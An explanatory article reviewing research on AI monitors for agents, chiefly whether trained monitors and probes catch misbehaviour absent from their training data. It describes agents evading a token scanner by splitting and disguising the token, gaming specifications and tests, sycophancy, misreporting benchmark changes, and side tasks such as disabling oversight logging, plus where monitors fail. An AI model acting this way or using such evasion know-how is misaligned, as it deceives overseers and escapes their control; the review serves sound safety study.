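# Do trained AI monitors catch misbehaviour they were not trained on?

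## What a trained monitor is and how its transfer is measured

In AI safety, a monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's output, actions or internal states and scores how likely misbehaviour is. Developers use monitors mostly to watch agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many of the incidents they want to catch are mundane. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a few from an internal log: agents deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. Asking a person to approve every action offers limited protection, because users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of the requests and over time stop reading them closely.

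The simplest monitor is a prompted monitor, a general language model whose prompt describes what to look for and whose weights (the numbers set by training) stay unchanged. A trained monitor learns from labelled examples, usually transcripts, which record an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results on one task. Examples of real misbehaviour are scarce, and nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model to which OpenAI paused access after limited internal use revealed failures that its existing evaluations had missed. A training set built earlier would presumably have lacked those failures too. Much of the value of training a monitor therefore depends on transfer, which means improvement on a kind of data that was absent from training. The studies have reached opposite results on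 transfer.

### What a monitor reads and what its score sets off

Designers differ on how much of the transcript a monitor should read. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave their monitors the user's messages, the tool calls and the tool results. They removed the agent's written reasoning because it can misrepresent what drove an action and may become illegible in later models. Anthropic's prompted monitor for Claude Code reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, because the agent's prose might lead the monitor to a wrong verdict and tool results can contain hostile instructions from outside. When Anthropic added both back, performance on its test of overeager actions fell. OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents reads the entire trajectory, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to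 something the user would have refused.

A monitor usually outputs a number. The monitors of Storf and colleagues write an explanation and then a suspicion score from 1 to 10. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) uses two formats. In one, the model immediately answers 1 or 0, and the score is the probability it assigns to 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0. In the other, the model reasons first and then gives a score from 0 to 100. A threshold turns either score into a decision to flag or to let pass.

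Systems respond to flags in different ways. In Claude Code, the monitor blocks the action, and the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the session stops and is handed to a human. Anthropic has since made this arrangement the default on several of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). OpenAI's monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue. Research on monitoring often assumes a fixed budget for human review instead. In *Back to Basics* (2026), for example, the monitor's prompt states that auditors will look at only the most suspicious 1% of scores. A false alarm that makes an agent retry once is much easier to tolerate than one that takes up an hour of a specialist's time.

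### Four ways of making a monitor

Suppose a company wants to find backdoors in the code that its agent writes. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that lets in anyone who knows about it, such as a login function that accepts one secret password for every account.

The company could simply prompt a general model, describing backdoors and asking for a score. This takes no labelled data.

Another way to train a monitor is to write many prompts, test each on labelled transcripts and keep the best. Storf and colleagues did this with 15 prompts and three language models, then tried to improve the best prompts by hand and with automatic prompt-rewriting software. The model's weights don't change, but the result counts as a trained monitor because the prompt is chosen using labelled examples.

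Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of one task. Martin and Roger showed a model a question and a transcript and trained it only on the single token (a word or piece of a word) that answers the question. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) instead replaced a model's last layer with a classifier and retrained the whole model.

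A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal states, or activations, that the monitored model computes for each token, rather than the model's text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, a linear probe. Training on labelled examples sets a list of weights w. The probe multiplies w with the activations at every token, averages the results over the text and compares the average with a threshold. Because the monitored model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. McKenzie and colleagues report that probes need six orders of magnitude less computation than monitors of similar accuracy that run a separate language model. However, the operator needs access to the monitored model's internals.

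The methods can also be combined. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe's score. They used the probe's classification when the score fell below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sent the uncertain cases in between to a prompted model. This cascade used the prompted model for less than 10% of inputs and still missed fewer attacks than the prompted model did alone.

### Four changes a monitor may meet

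Say the company has fine-tuned its monitor on transcripts of one agent that builds web applications and sometimes plants a secret password. Several things can change after training.

The misbehaviour may be of a new kind. For example, the same agent, working on the same sort of application, might forge test results or send customer records to an outside address. There is no secret password in these cases, so what the monitor learned about suspicious login code is of little use.

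The environment may be new. For example, the agent may still plant backdoors, but in cloud servers it is configuring, where the backdoor is an extra administrator account. A change in text length can also count as a new environment. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalised badly to long ones, and that training directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much.

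Another agent may also take over the work, with its own habits of naming, commenting and structuring code. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) groups pairs of programs by who wrote the honest one and who wrote the backdoored one. With a threshold that flagged 2% of honest programs, a monitor built on Anthropic's Sonnet 5 caught 85% of the backdoors in one set and 6% in another. On problems where the backdoored programs from both sets demonstrably gave a wrong result on a legal input, it caught 74% and 72%. Part of the apparent effect of authorship may therefore have come from whether the backdoors worked.

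A new agent is a bigger change for a probe, because the probe then reads activations from a different model than the one it was trained on. Even updating or compressing the same model raises this problem, which *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) studies in two openly available models. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) gets around the problem by passing other models' transcripts through Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and having the probe read Qwen's activations.

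Finally, the agent may adapt its behaviour to the monitor because it has information about it or has trained against it. In a case OpenAI describes, a simple scanner blocked an agent's attempt to use an access token, so the agent split the token into two fragments, disguised them and reassembled them while the program ran. It told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Human attackers adapt too, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements did not much reduce the success of adaptive attacks on their probes.

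Real deployments tend to combine these changes. A test that changes both the environment and the misbehaviour can show that a monitor fails, but not which change was responsible.

### Shortcut learning

A monitor can do very well in training and still fail under any of these changes, because the rule it has learned may have little to do with misbehaviour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such rules shortcuts: they work on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Suppose the company had one model write all its honest programs and another write all the backdoored ones. A classifier could learn to tell the two models apart by the style of their comments. It would score almost perfectly on new programs from the same two models, but would be useless against backdoors planted by an author who comments in the honest model's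 style. Exposing this flaw takes an out-of-distribution test, which uses data of a different kind from the training data. An in-distribution test, which uses data of the same kind, cannot expose it because comment style still separates the honest programs from the backdoored ones.

Synthetic training data carry this risk. When McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write conversations with high and low stakes, the first attempts relied on particular words to convey the difference. The team changed how it generated the data, then used a classifier that looks only at which words occur to find and remove examples whose stakes were obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial". *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* studies probes that detect whether an agent has read malicious instructions planted in outside content. The researchers withheld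 entire attack settings from training and took the drop in performance on those settings as a rough sign of reliance on shortcuts. The drop shrank as the training set grew.

Fine-tuned language models have a related weakness. Martin and Roger found that a model trained to answer one question sometimes kept answering it after the prompt changed to a different one, if the transcripts looked like those from training.

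### Error rates and ranking scores

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, judge monitors by two error rates:

miss rate = harmful cases not flagged / all harmful cases

false alarm rate = harmless cases flagged / all harmless cases

The detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the two stages of Anthropic's prompted monitor show how large this tradeoff can be. The fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of real overeager actions. Adding a second stage, which reasons about what the first flagged, cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses among only 52 real overeager actions. The full monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle out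 data.

Researchers who want to compare monitors without settling on a threshold use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one:

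AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless transcript, in which the harmful transcript has the higher score. If two harmful transcripts score 9 and 4 and two harmless ones score 5 and 2, the harmful transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect monitor reaches 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The curve in the name plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax.

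Most of that curve doesn't matter in practice, because nobody would run a monitor that flags half of all harmless work. Storf and colleagues therefore report partial AUROC, the average detection rate over false alarm rates from 0 to 20%. A perfect monitor still scores 1, but one that rates cases at random scores 0.1, because its detection rate equals its false alarm rate. A partial AUROC of 0.5 is far above chance, whereas an ordinary AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Martin and Roger sometimes use a stricter version that covers false alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale.

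A monitor can rank harmful cases above most harmless ones and still miss them at a practical threshold. Gao tested a probe on an agent that had encountered planted instructions and measured an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent went on to carry out the instructions. This can happen when a small group of harmless cases scores above all the harmful ones. Most pairs of harmful and harmless cases are still in the right order, so the AUROC is high, but a threshold strict enough to avoid flagging that group misses every harmful case. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced nearly twice that rate on the test data. Gao treats the result as weakly supported because the study had fewer than the 40 harmful cases its plan required.

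Gao also notes that the false alarm rate depends on whether it is counted per action or per task. If a monitor raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions, and a task contains ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm in the task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the errors are independent. Coarse scores also limit how low the false alarm rate can go. If a monitor gives its top score to 3% of harmless transcripts, any threshold that flags anything has a false alarm rate of at least 3%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) derives the general form of this limit.

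### Why rare misbehaviour makes false alarms expensive

Suppose 100,000 transcripts contain 10 harmful ones, and a monitor has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate. It flags 8 of the 10. It also flags 1% of the other 99,990, which is about 1,000. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript has less than a 1% chance of finding anything wrong. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) states the general rule under the heading of the base-rate fallacy:

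share of flags that are true = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of all cases that are harmful, t is the detection rate, and f is the false alarm rate. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 90% would give the reviewer one more true flag, while cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 900 false flags.

On a benchmark where half the transcripts are harmful, 99% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* gives little weight to precision (the share of flags that are correct) measured on benchmarks. In deployment, the capacity for human review determines how many false alarms are tolerable, and therefore where the threshold is set.

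One harmful transcript in 10,000 is a plausible rate. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories, and none at the highest severity. Many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The count excludes any misbehaviour the monitor missed, so the true rate could be higher.

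Human review does not necessarily remove false flags either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors flagged any assignment they thought was at least 50% likely to be sabotaged. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged and the auditors kept those error rates, 1.6% of their flags would be correct.

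### The comparisons that a claim of transfer needs

If the company's backdoor monitor reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on transcripts of data theft, which were not in its training data, that score alone is not evidence of transfer. The underlying model might have done as well before any training. The first step is therefore to measure the untrained monitor, which is the same model without the training, on the same test.

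The company also needs to find out how much there was to gain. For that it trains a second copy of the model on examples of data theft and tests it on other examples of data theft. With both figures in hand it can compute the share of the gain that transferred:

share of gain recovered = (transfer score − untrained score) / (target-trained score − untrained score)

If the untrained monitor scored 0.70, the backdoor monitor 0.85 and the monitor trained on data theft 0.90, the share would be (0.85 − 0.70) / (0.90 − 0.70), or 75%. Martin and Roger report transfer this way. A negative share means training made the monitor worse on the new data.

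When the untrained and target-trained scores are close together, small measurement errors change the ratio a lot, and a recovered share of 50% may mean a gain of only half a percentage point. The ratio also depends on how well the researchers tuned the target-trained monitor, since a weak one makes transfer look better than it is. In the experiments of Storf and colleagues, a prompt tuned on transcripts from the test environments did no better than prompts tuned on synthetic transcripts, so the ratio is not informative there.

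The comparison should also include a stronger prompted model, because the company could buy one instead of training a monitor. McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with prompted models and with probes trained on the target data. Probes trained only on synthetic conversations matched medium-sized prompted models, but the largest prompted models ranked cases better. At a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. Adding as few as 32 examples from the target data improved the probe noticeably, and with more examples it outperformed the strongest prompted model.

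A fair test compares a trained monitor with a well-prompted model. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes beat much larger prompted models, but nobody had put much work into the prompt. Kramár and colleagues guarded against this problem by trying eight more prompts, none of which helped significantly. If a trained monitor only matches a well-prompted model, the remaining reason to use it is lower cost, which can be a strong reason. Kramár and colleagues' cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors on the test data than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the running cost.

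## Training on one category of misbehaviour and testing on another

The most direct way to test transfer to new misbehaviour is to train a monitor on one category and test it on another. Yang and colleagues did this with AutoMonitor-Bench, a benchmark they built mainly to compare prompted monitors. They fine-tuned a small open model on several kinds of misbehaviour and concluded that training mostly improves detection of the kind the model has seen. Their error rates support that conclusion when the training data is insecure code. The results for other training data are less clear, because training often changed how readily the monitor flagged anything, which can look like transfer or hide it.

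### Three categories of paired answers

AutoMonitor-Bench contains 3,010 test samples, half harmful and half harmless. Each harmful response is paired with a harmless one written for the same task, so a monitor can't do well just by recognising dangerous topics. The samples fall into three categories.

Safety and permission violations make up 1,172 samples, of which 976 are code. The code comes from a dataset that Betley and colleagues made to study how training on insecure code affects a model's wider behaviour. The dataset pairs a secure and an insecure solution to each programming task. In one pair, the insecure web page template switches off escaping, the step that stops text typed by a user from running as code in someone else's browser. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the assistant in the insecure half always writes such code unasked and without warning. The other 196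 samples are answers to harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. Yang and colleagues labelled the chosen answer harmless and the other harmful. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since the better of two answers can still be harmful.

Sycophancy and bias (962 samples) covers answers that follow a misleading hint. The researchers added hints towards a wrong answer to moral questions and to maths and science problems. A hint might be a user's claim to be certain the answer is D, a metadata tag containing an answer, or a fake security alert that leaks one. They kept a response as harmful only if the same model had answered correctly without the hint and then switched to the wrong answer it suggested. This excludes ordinary mistakes, but it also makes the harmful response always wrong and the harmless one always right,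 so a monitor could tell them apart by solving the problem, without noticing the hint.

Specification gaming (876 samples) means exploiting a loophole in how a task or its grading is set up instead of achieving the task's purpose. The researchers added a temptation to existing tasks, such as a mention in the prompt that an automatic reviewer reads the author's notes, or that the system trusts the model's own report on whether its tests passed. A response counted as gaming only if two PhD students reviewed it and both agreed. This broad category includes reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting the grader, but also a choice between a quick fix and a proper repair for a failing login service. A poor choice in the login case looks more like bad judgement under pressure than cheating.

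### Six trained monitors

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. The full training corpus has 153,581 samples in five groups:

- 23,023 samples of secure and insecure code
- 19,504 answers to harmful requests
- 40,140 sycophancy samples based on questions
- 56,204 sycophancy samples based on reasoning problems, with the model's written reasoning
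- 14,710 sycophancy samples based on reasoning problems, without it

These add up to exactly 153,581, so training included no samples from the specification gaming category. The categories overlap a little, though, because some of the sycophancy samples involve a model copying an answer from leaked evaluation metadata, which many people would call gaming the test.

The researchers trained one monitor on each group and a sixth on the whole corpus. Each monitor judges whether a response contains misbehaviour. The table gives the miss rate and then the false alarm rate on each part of the benchmark.

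| Training data | Insecure code | Harmful requests | Sycophancy, questions | Sycophancy, reasoning | Gaming, code | Gaming, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.17 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.05 | 0.62 / 0.06 | 0.49 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.11 |
| Code | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.39 | 0.57 / 0.02 | 0.69 / 0.00 | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.47 / 0.00 |
| Harmful requests | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.13 / 0.16 | 0.63 / 0.02 | 0.70 / 0.04 | 0.60 / 0.11 | 0.29 / 0.03 |
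| Sycophancy, questions | 0.21 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.93 | 0.05 / 0.66 | 0.02 / 0.85 | 0.07 / 0.89 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning not shown | 0.61 / 0.31 | 0.19 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.41 / 0.27 | 0.28 / 0.14 |
| Sycophancy, reasoning shown | 0.40 / 0.47 | 0.15 / 0.82 | 0.14 / 0.52 | 0.11 / 0.61 | 0.29 / 0.79 | 0.08 / 0.69 |
| Full corpus | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.17 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.25 | 0.70 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.02 |

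### A specialist in insecure code

Training on code had the largest effect on its own category. The monitor's miss rate on insecure code fell from 59% to 0%, and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 49% to 86%.

The monitor probably learned to look for security holes. The gaming samples in code come from collections of short Python exercises, where cheating can mean writing the expected answers directly into the program. Such a program has no security hole, so a monitor that looks only for those will let it pass. Training on code didn't even help with harmful requests, which belong to the same broad category. The monitor flagged less overall, so it missed more harmful requests (0.27 instead of 0.17) and raised fewer false alarms (0.39 instead of 0.51).

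The perfect score on insecure code also calls for some caution because the training and test samples, though their answers don't overlap, come from the same narrow source. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which reuses the data of Betley and colleagues, describes their held-out test prompts as mostly about Python web applications built with the Flask framework. Its researchers added general programming exercises to test slightly further from the training data. Yang and colleagues have no such second source of insecure code, so their miss rate of 0.00 may not hold for security holes in, say, an operating system or a payment system written in another language.

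### Why flagging nearly everything is not transfer

The monitor trained on sycophancy questions missed only 7% of gaming in code and 1% of gaming in questions, although it had seen neither in training. But its false alarm rates ranged from 64% to 93%, so the miss rates alone make it look more successful than it was.

The gaming in code category has 149 pairs, each with one gaming response and one honest one. This monitor flagged about 139 of the gaming responses and about 133 of the honest ones, so only 51% of its flags were correct, compared with 50% for flagging at random.

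Because random flagging gives equal detection and false alarm rates, the gap between the two shows how well a monitor tells harmful responses from harmless ones at its current threshold:

gap = detection rate − false alarm rate = 1 − miss rate − false alarm rate

On gaming in code, the untrained model had a gap of 1 − 0.49 − 0.35 = 0.16. Training on sycophancy questions reduced the gap to 1 − 0.07 − 0.89 = 0.04, so the monitor got worse at telling gaming from honest work. On insecure code, the miss rate fell by 38 percentage points and the false alarm rate rose by 38, so the gap stayed at 0.12.

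An operator could get almost the same results as the trained monitor without training, by using the untrained model and also flagging a random 83% of the code responses it lets through. The miss rate on gaming would fall to 0.08 and the false alarm rate would rise to 0.89.

The monitor also flagged 66% of harmless answers to sycophancy questions, the category it was trained on. It never learned to recognise sycophancy reliably, so its failure on other categories is poor evidence about whether knowledge of sycophancy transfers. The mix of training examples may have contributed, since the training data, unlike the test data, was not required to include a matching harmless answer for each harmful one.

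### Specification gaming after training on everything else

The monitor trained on the full corpus is the closest to what a developer would build, because a developer would train on every kind of misbehaviour available and hope the monitor also catches other kinds. It missed 70% of the gaming in code, while the untrained model missed 49%. Yang and colleagues read this as a failure to generalise.

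That reading is less certain because the false alarm rate fell from 0.35 to 0.07, and the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate widened slightly, from 0.16 to 0.23. On gaming in questions, the miss rate hardly changed, going from 0.33 to 0.35, while the false alarm rate fell from 0.11 to 0.02. After training, the monitor flagged much less readily, but by this measure it was no worse at telling gaming from honest work.

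If 10 in 10,000 code responses involve gaming, the untrained model would catch about 5 and raise roughly 3,500 false alarms, while the trained monitor would catch about 3 and raise roughly 700. A company with few reviewers might well prefer the trained monitor, although 700 false alarms for 3 catches is still a poor ratio.

It is hard to say whether the improvement counts as transfer, because the monitors output only true or false. If the researchers had recorded a score, such as the probability the model assigns to "true", they could have made the untrained model stricter until its false alarm rate matched the trained monitor's 0.07, and then compared detection rates. A crude alternative is to discard four in five of the untrained model's flags at random, which would lower its false alarm rate to 0.07 and leave it catching 10% of gaming in code, compared with the trained monitor's 30%. But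 a sensible threshold would discard the least suspicious flags first, so the untrained model would do better than 10%, and perhaps as well as the trained monitor.

Training on harmful requests gives firmer evidence of transfer. On gaming in questions, the trained monitor's miss rate fell from 0.33 to 0.29 and its false alarm rate from 0.11 to 0.03. A change of threshold alone can't lower both rates, so the monitor itself improved. The drop in misses was about 12 of 289 cases and could be chance, but the drop in false alarms was about 23 of 289 and is less likely to be. Both sets consist of questions with answers in ordinary prose, so the monitor may have become better at judging that kind of text without learning much about misbehaviour.

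### The same test on a larger model

Yang and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters, to check whether the smaller model's size had caused the failures. The main failures recurred. After training on code, the miss rate on gaming in code rose from 0.43 to 0.90. After training on the full corpus, that miss rate was 0.78, and the false alarm rate fell from 0.47 to under 0.01.

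Training on harmful requests also helped the larger model. On gaming in questions, the miss rate fell from 0.37 to 0.35 and the false alarm rate from 0.13 to 0.02. On gaming in code, the miss rate stayed at about 0.44 while the false alarm rate fell from 0.47 to 0.19. The smaller model had shown no clear gain on code, because it raised fewer false alarms but missed more gaming.

Other results differed between the two models. After training on sycophancy questions, the larger model had a false alarm rate of 0.18 on that category, compared with 0.66 for the smaller one. The share of gaming it caught in questions also rose from 63% before training to 88%, while its false alarm rate there rose from 0.13 to 0.21. This may be real transfer from sycophancy to gaming. In code, however, the same monitor still flagged 79% of honest responses.

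The reverse happened with sycophancy on reasoning problems when the written reasoning was left out. Training on this category helped the smaller model and hurt the larger one. The smaller model's rates of misses and false alarms on the category were both 4% after training. On sycophancy on questions, its misses fell from 54% to 14%, while its false alarms rose from 5% to 12%. The larger model's misses rose from 53% to 64% on the reasoning problems, and they also rose on the questions.

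Yang and colleagues used one random seed throughout. Repeating the training with other seeds would show whether these reversals depend on model size or arose by chance in a single run. For now, two findings deserve more weight because they hold for both models. Training on code makes a monitor overlook gaming, and training on harmful requests reduces false alarms on gaming with little or no loss in detection when the gaming occurs in questions.

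### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment has no monitor trained on specification gaming, so there is no way to calculate what share of the possible gain transferred, or to know how far below 0.70 any training could have brought the miss rate. The category itself may be hard, since its samples range from hardcoded test answers to questions of professional judgement.

Prompted monitors, which offer a partial check, also struggled. When simply asked to report whether there was misbehaviour, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of specification gaming with a false alarm rate of 55%, and DeepSeek-V3 missed 10% with a false alarm rate of 65%. Asking Gemini to quote evidence cut its misses to 5% but raised its false alarm rate to 75%. Showing it a few labelled examples instead cut its misses to 15%, with a false alarm rate of 56%. Yang and colleagues conclude that rewording the prompt mostly trades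 one kind of error for the other.

The Qwen3-4B monitor trained on the full corpus missed about 47% of all gaming samples, across code and questions, at a false alarm rate of about 0.04. This makes it more usable than Gemini where misbehaviour is rare. Training explains only part of this result, because the untrained Qwen model already missed just 38%, at a false alarm rate of 0.19. The comparison was also mainly limited to models that cost less than $10 per million output tokens, so a company willing to pay more might find a better prompted monitor.

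Two features of the test samples limit what the results imply for monitoring agents. First, the researchers planted the temptations in the gaming tasks, because in natural failures it is often impossible to tell gaming from incompetence. A model that finds its own loophole may leave less obvious signs. Second, most samples are a single request and response, typically between tens and several thousand tokens long. Judging one Python exercise, for example, does not require a monitor to connect the many steps of an agent's transcript.

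## Tuning monitors on synthetic transcripts and testing them in working environments

Current models rarely scheme on their own, so Storf and colleagues had language models write 2,000 transcripts from a definition of scheming. They tuned monitors on these and tested the monitors on 7,500 complete transcripts of agents running real commands. Unlike Yang and colleagues, who changed the kind of misbehaviour between training and test, they kept the definition of misbehaviour the same and changed the environment and how the transcripts were produced.

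### From a written definition to 2,000 transcripts

Under the definition, an agent schemes when it pursues a goal that conflicts with its task and deliberately hides this from the people overseeing it. Harmful mistakes and open disobedience don't count, nor do borderline cases where reasonable people might disagree about how serious or deliberate the behaviour was. The idea of having a model turn written rules into training examples comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. Storf and colleagues built two pipelines on this idea, STRIDE and Gloom, and took 1,000 transcripts from each, half of them harmless. In a preliminary study, larger sets hardly changed which monitor prompts performed best.

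STRIDE writes a whole transcript at once. The researchers listed 77 settings, such as a high-frequency trading firm and a mental health chatbot, along with 376 ordinary tasks and 73 harmful goals. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives one combination and makes up everything in the transcript, including the results of the agent's commands. Claude Sonnet 4 then rates from 1 to 10 how closely the transcript resembles a recording of a real agent. If the rating is below 7, Gemini gets the feedback and tries again, and most transcripts pass within three or four rounds. At first this loop tended to delete the misbehaviour, because Claude's feedback described the scheming as unrealistic. The researchers fixed this by telling the models to disregard the scheming when judging realism.

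In one STRIDE transcript, a user asks an agent to compare two models on a safety benchmark. The agent notices 58 duplicated questions, keeps the easier version of each, and reports the change as an improvement in data quality. This makes both models look safer than they are, but readers would see nothing alarming in the transcript unless they asked why the agent kept the easier versions.

Gloom builds a transcript turn by turn. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an agent with a secret goal, and another simulates the computer, making up a plausible output for each command. The harmless transcripts can include a clumsy agent that causes accidental damage, so a monitor has to tell mistakes from scheming. Gloom's transcripts have a median length of about 21,800 tokens, against 4,500 for STRIDE. Scheming in Gloom more often spans many steps, while a STRIDE agent usually does its harm in a few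 commands.

### Filters that know the secret goal

Some of these transcripts are faulty. For instance, an agent told to scheme may fail to do so, which leaves its transcript with a false label. The researchers used language models to find and remove such cases. But a model that simply looks for scheming in a transcript is doing the same task as the monitor, and would probably miss the same scheming. It would discard the best-hidden scheming as failed examples, and monitors would then score well on the remaining transcripts.

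Storf and colleagues therefore told the filters what the agent had planned. Checking that an agent carried out a known plan is much easier than discovering an unknown one. In STRIDE, Gemini also had to identify the messages that contained the misbehaviour, and the filter confirmed that they existed and showed it. Gloom's filter had explicit instructions not to give scheming a lower score for being hard to see.

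This protects well-hidden scheming from deletion, but it can't add kinds of scheming that the generating model never produced. When the researchers compared prompt selection with heavier tuning, they also ran the STRIDE monitor on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Gloom monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same models that had generated the transcripts. A model may detect scheming more easily in transcripts it generated, so a high score on synthetic transcripts is weak evidence until the monitor has been tested on transcripts from another source.

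### Five environments where code checks the outcome

The test transcripts come from ControlArena, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute that runs agents in isolated computer systems. Storf and colleagues collected 1,500 transcripts in each of five environments, with a third from each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In half of the runs, the agent received a side task, which is a harmful objective to pursue in secret. They removed that instruction before showing the transcript to a monitor.

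| Environment | What the agent works with | Example of an ordinary task | Example of a side task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Email, calendars and banking tools | Transfer funds | Leak account details |
| BashBench | The command line of a Linux machine | Extract error logs | Download and run a malicious script |
| Infrastructure-as-Code | Configuration files for cloud servers | Add a storage bucket | Add a hidden administrator account |
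| RogueEval | Code that runs or evaluates AI models, including the agent itself | Fix a bug in that code | Disable the logging used for oversight |
| SHADE-Arena | Email, documents and online services | Schedule a meeting | Forward sensitive emails to an outsider |

After each run, code checks whether the side task succeeded. For example, if the agent's goal was to break a logging function, the code runs that function and checks what it does. No language model takes part in the labelling, so the labels can't inherit a language model's blind spots.

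However, the check can only confirm that an agent completed the side task. In about 49% of the runs with a side task, the agent did not complete it, and the researchers excluded those runs. An agent that tried and failed can leave the system in the same state as one that ignored the instruction, so labelling both as scheming would have put harmless transcripts among the harmful ones.

Excluding failed attempts makes the labels more reliable but the result narrower. The scores measure how well monitors detect completed sabotage, not how often they would notice a failed attempt. A developer would want to know about failed attempts too, since one could be the first warning that a model is scheming. The exclusion could make the test easier or harder. The test may be easier because an agent that completes its side task has done something harmful for the monitor to find. But clumsy agents probably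 fail more often, and dropping their attempts would make the test harder.

Another weakness is that nobody checked the harmless half of the data. Every run without a side task counts as harmless, even if the agent cheated on its own initiative. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, which describes a 2025 prototype built with the same software, reports that agents with no side task sometimes faked test output or installed empty stand-ins for missing software so that the tests would pass. In the ControlArena test, flagging such a run counts as a false alarm. This is consistent with the design, since Storf and colleagues chose side tasks far more serious than reward hacking, but a developer might want some of those runs flagged.

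### What prompt selection gained

The first trained monitors came from a search over 45 combinations of 15 prompts and three language models. The combination that did best on Gloom reached a partial AUROC of 0.853 on ControlArena, and the best on STRIDE reached 0.866. This means they caught 85% to 87% of the sabotage on average at low false alarm rates. For comparison, Storf and colleagues also ran a one-sentence prompt that asks for a suspicion score and doesn't mention scheming, which reached 0.735.

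The gain of about 0.12 or 0.13 shows that a tuned monitor can improve in environments it wasn't tuned on. It is less clear how much the labelled transcripts contributed, because a company doesn't need them to write a prompt that describes scheming. Frontier models wrote 12 of the 15 prompts from the definition alone, and the researchers wrote the other three. The researchers used the labels only to choose among the 15.

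The difference between the top-ranked prompt and the median one is a fairer measure of what the labels added. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the top-ranked prompt on STRIDE also did better on ControlArena than the median prompt, which did better than the worst. The top-ranked prompt on Gloom did slightly worse on ControlArena than the median one, though the difference was within the margin of error. So the Gloom transcripts were good enough to rule out a bad prompt but didn't help to find the best one. The top-ranked prompt on STRIDE was one of the three that the researchers had written by hand and included only as a lower bound.

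### Why heavier tuning mostly failed

The researchers then tried to improve the prompts by hand, in at most three rounds. In each round they looked for groups of similar errors, found another monitor that had judged those cases correctly, and copied the relevant part of its reasoning into the prompt. They wrote five versions, from a gentle hint to a strict rule, and kept the one that scored best on synthetic transcripts set aside for the purpose.

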